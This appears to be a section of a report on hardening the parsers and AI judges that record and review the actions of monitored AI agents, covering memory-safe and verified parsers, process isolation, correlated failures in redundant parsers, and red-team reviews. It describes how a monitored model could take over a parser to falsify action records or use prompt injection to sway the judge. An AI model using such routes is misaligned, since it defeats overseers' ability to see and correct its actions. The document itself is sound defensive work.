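The best measurements come from Android, where developers increasingly write new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust. Google (2024) reported that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell in Google's 2024 data, so the drop in share wasn't just the result of other flaws becoming more common.

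Vander Stoep also estimates about 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Android's Rust code, compared with about 1,000 per million lines of its C and C++. At those rates, a 5,000-line parser would contain about five such flaws in C or C++ and 0.001 in Rust. The true difference may be smaller, because the Rust figure rests on a single flaw in about 5 million lines, and people have had many more years to find flaws in the older code. Google was also making its C and C++ safer at the same time, so the switch to Rust doesn't explain all of the improvement. But these problems would have to be enormous to cancel a more than thousandfold difference.

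The single flaw is informative because it was in code for handling images, a job much like parsing. It was in a block marked "unsafe", where Rust allows operations the compiler can't check. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. Google fixed the flaw before any public release, and Android's memory allocator would have turned an attack into a crash. A crash is much better than a takeover, but a monitor that crashes may still lose records.

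The same problem can occur in a monitor written in Python, which Chromium classes as memory-safe, because Python libraries often use C code for speed. Chromium treats Java functions that only pass data to unsafe code as unsafe, and an auditor should treat Python functions the same way.

Machine-checked proofs go further than a safe language. A programmer states exactly what the parser should do, and a proof checker confirms that the code does it for every possible input, whereas tests can only sample the inputs. Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic*, built such parsers for CBOR, a binary format structured like JSON. They proved that the code never misuses memory, that it follows the specification, and that each value has only one valid encoding in the strict version of the format. CBOR values can be nested, and deep nesting could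 exhaust an ordinary parser's stack, the memory a program uses to keep track of nested steps. Their parsers use a constant amount of stack however deep the nesting goes.

Their tool also checks a schema for ambiguity and then generates the parser and serializer from it, in C or safe Rust, so a laboratory could get both programs from one description of its records. Ramananandro and colleagues found the generated code's speed and memory use competitive with common unverified libraries. But they had to adapt the published descriptions of two security standards before the tool could prove them unambiguous, so a laboratory should expect to revise an existing format too.

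A proof shows that the parser matches its specification, but the specification can still be wrong. If it omits a field for a command's exit status, even a parser proven correct will not report whether the command succeeded.

### A parser with nothing to steal

The parser should run in its own process, without credentials or network access. It needs to read bytes from one place and write finished records to another. A model that takes control of this process can't use it to open the database, send messages or change the judge.

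Chromium describes the same arrangement for images. A process with few privileges converts a complex image file into plain pixel data, and a more powerful process reads only the pixels. Even if a malicious file takes over the first process, the second still handles only a very simple format. In a monitor, the isolated parser would convert a record into something like the six-field format, and the program that writes to the database would check those fields again.

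Isolation protects everything outside the process, but not the records passing through it. A model that controlled the parser could replace "deleted directory" with "listed directory", and the record would still be valid. The laboratory can limit this by starting a fresh process for each agent, so that an agent that takes over its parser can't alter the records of others. It can also keep the original bytes, with their authentication, and parse a random sample again on another machine.

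### Do two parsers fail together?

A laboratory could give every record to two independently written parsers and compare the results. Existing safety systems work this way. Knight and Leveson report in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that the Airbus A310 ran two programs for part of its wing controls and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Swedish railway signals turned red when their two programs disagreed. If the parsers disagreed, a monitor could store the record separately and alert someone.

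This works only if the two parsers rarely make the same mistake. Suppose each has a 4% chance of an exploitable flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both parsers have one is 0.16%. But if a quarter of that 4% comes from a mistake that both teams would make, the chance is about 1.1%, roughly seven times as high.

Knight and Leveson's experiment, published in 1986, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared 241 results per test with those of a trusted reference program.

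Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults affected more than one program, and all the common faults that the researchers analysed affected programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They didn't blame the specification, which they had already corrected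 using experience from an earlier study. In a parser, the hard parts are probably lengths, nesting and unusual characters.

Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The researchers had studied one small program, and their original conclusion was that voting among several versions could still help, but less than the theory of independent failures predicts.

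Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, 48 of which produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed the same test in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Changing the programming language often made no difference. Among the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

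In Ron and colleagues' analysis, the most common error was a mistake in geometry. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but a complete specification, though worth having, would not have prevented this one.

They also found that voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program accounted for over half of the failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting is good at overruling one bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three share.

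Using the same model for every version makes the problem worse. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when all five came from one model. Changing the prompt had almost no effect. Most of the models were small or are now old, so newer ones might make fewer mistakes, but they could still share the mistakes that remain.

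Shared failures were more common on unusual inputs, such as values at the edge of the permitted range. This is particularly bad for a monitor because an adversary can search for one input that defeats both parsers, whereas the experiments mostly measured how often programs failed on inputs that nobody had chosen to cause trouble. Butler and Finelli also argue, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments can't establish independence for extremely reliable software. A laboratory therefore shouldn't multiply two small failure rates and report the result as the risk.

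A second parser also gives the model another program to attack. In the example with a shared mistake, the chance that at least one parser has an exploitable flaw rises from 4% to about 7%. If controlling one parser lets the model change the database or the comparison, adding the second parser makes the monitor less secure. Both parsers need to be isolated, and the comparing program should be simple enough to check by hand. The best second parser probably comes from a different team and a different model, and shares no code or libraries with the first.

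### A review under full disclosure

A laboratory can test whether its monitor depends on its design being secret by giving one group of security testers the complete design and another group none of it, then comparing their results. Security companies call these white-box and black-box tests. The keys, sampling choices and held-out test cases stay secret from both groups, because the monitor is supposed to depend on their secrecy.

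In a hypothetical review, 40 testers each have two weeks with an isolated copy of the monitor. They can send it text as an agent would, and they succeed if it loses or misreads the record of a harmful action. The laboratory randomly assigns them to two groups, only one of which gets the design documents. If testers could choose, the best ones might all pick the same group, which would bias the comparison.

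| | Complete design | No design |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 20 | 20 |
| Testers who succeeded | 12 | 5 |
| Success rate | 60% | 25% |

The difference of 35 percentage points estimates how much the monitor's security depended on secrecy. With so few testers, luck could account for much of it. The standard error, which measures how far such a difference typically strays by chance, is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 20) ≈ 0.146,

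or about 15 points. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 6 to 64 points. Secrecy probably helped, but the review can't establish whether it helped slightly or enormously. Halving the uncertainty would take four times as many testers.

The 60% success rate among the testers who knew everything matters more than the difference between the groups. It estimates how often a skilled adversary who knew the design would succeed, and it is far too high. A monitor that both groups beat 60% of the time would show no difference between them and still be useless. A good result is a low success rate among the testers who know everything. Even if none of the 20 had succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, since that rate would produce 20 failures in a row about one time in 20.

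Testers who are told nothing about the monitor's design may know less than the monitored model does. The laboratory could add a third group that receives only what the model can see, including its prompts and sandbox. If 10 of 20 testers in this group succeeded, keeping the rest of the design secret would lower the model's estimated success rate by only about 10 percentage points, a difference well within sampling error.

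AI testers could make large reviews affordable. But 200 attempts by one model are not equivalent to 200 independent testers, just as five programs written by one model are not five independent programs. The laboratory should calculate the sampling error from the variation between different models and testers, or it will be much too confident in its results. In METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring, a tester with inside access found real flaws, but there was no uninformed group for comparison, so the test could not measure how much the access helped.

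### What this costs

Replacing even one parser can take considerable engineering work. Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband* (2026) describes a new Rust parser for internet address lookups in a phone's modem. The team had to modify an existing library to run there, and that library depended on more than 30 other packages. The new code took up 371 kilobytes and accidentally replaced some of the modem's fast memory functions with slower ones. A monitor runs on ordinary servers, so size would matter less, but someone would still have to review and update the packages.

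Strict formats slow down later changes. If agents get a new kind of tool, engineers may have to add an event code, update the serializer, both parsers and the database together, and possibly revise a proof. Chromium acknowledges that the Rule of 2 sometimes keeps its developers from shipping features. It also acknowledges that giving every website its own network process would be safer but would need a huge number of processes. A laboratory with thousands of agents would have the same problem if it ran one parser process per agent.

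Safer languages may make up for some of this time. Vander Stoep found that Rust changes at Google spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and that developers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Developers may have chosen Rust for easier work, although he compared changes of similar size and many of the same people wrote in both languages.

The main remaining weakness, which no format can remove, is that someone or something has to read what the model wrote. A parser can confirm that a field contains 900 valid characters, but not that the text is honest. Chromium warns that data remains untrustworthy even after safe parsing, such as a correctly formed file path that leads somewhere it shouldn't. For an AI judge, the equivalent is a correctly formed sentence that persuades it to ignore the rest of the transcript. Companies outside AI monitoring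 have this problem too. In April 2026 Google called indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, "an evolving threat vector".

The judge can at least run with as few privileges as the parser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, compares the Rule of 2 to what he calls the lethal trifecta for AI agents, the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. A judge has to read untrusted content, and transcripts often contain private data, so the designer should remove its network access and tools. Its output can be limited to a score and a code from a fixed list, which leaves a manipulated judge few ways to do harm beyond giving the wrong verdict.

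Staff can find out how often that happens by regularly mixing held-out test cases into the judge's work. They can also apply simple rules to the fields that the model doesn't write. For example, if the operating system recorded that the model deleted a directory, a rule can flag the deletion however persuasively the model explained it.
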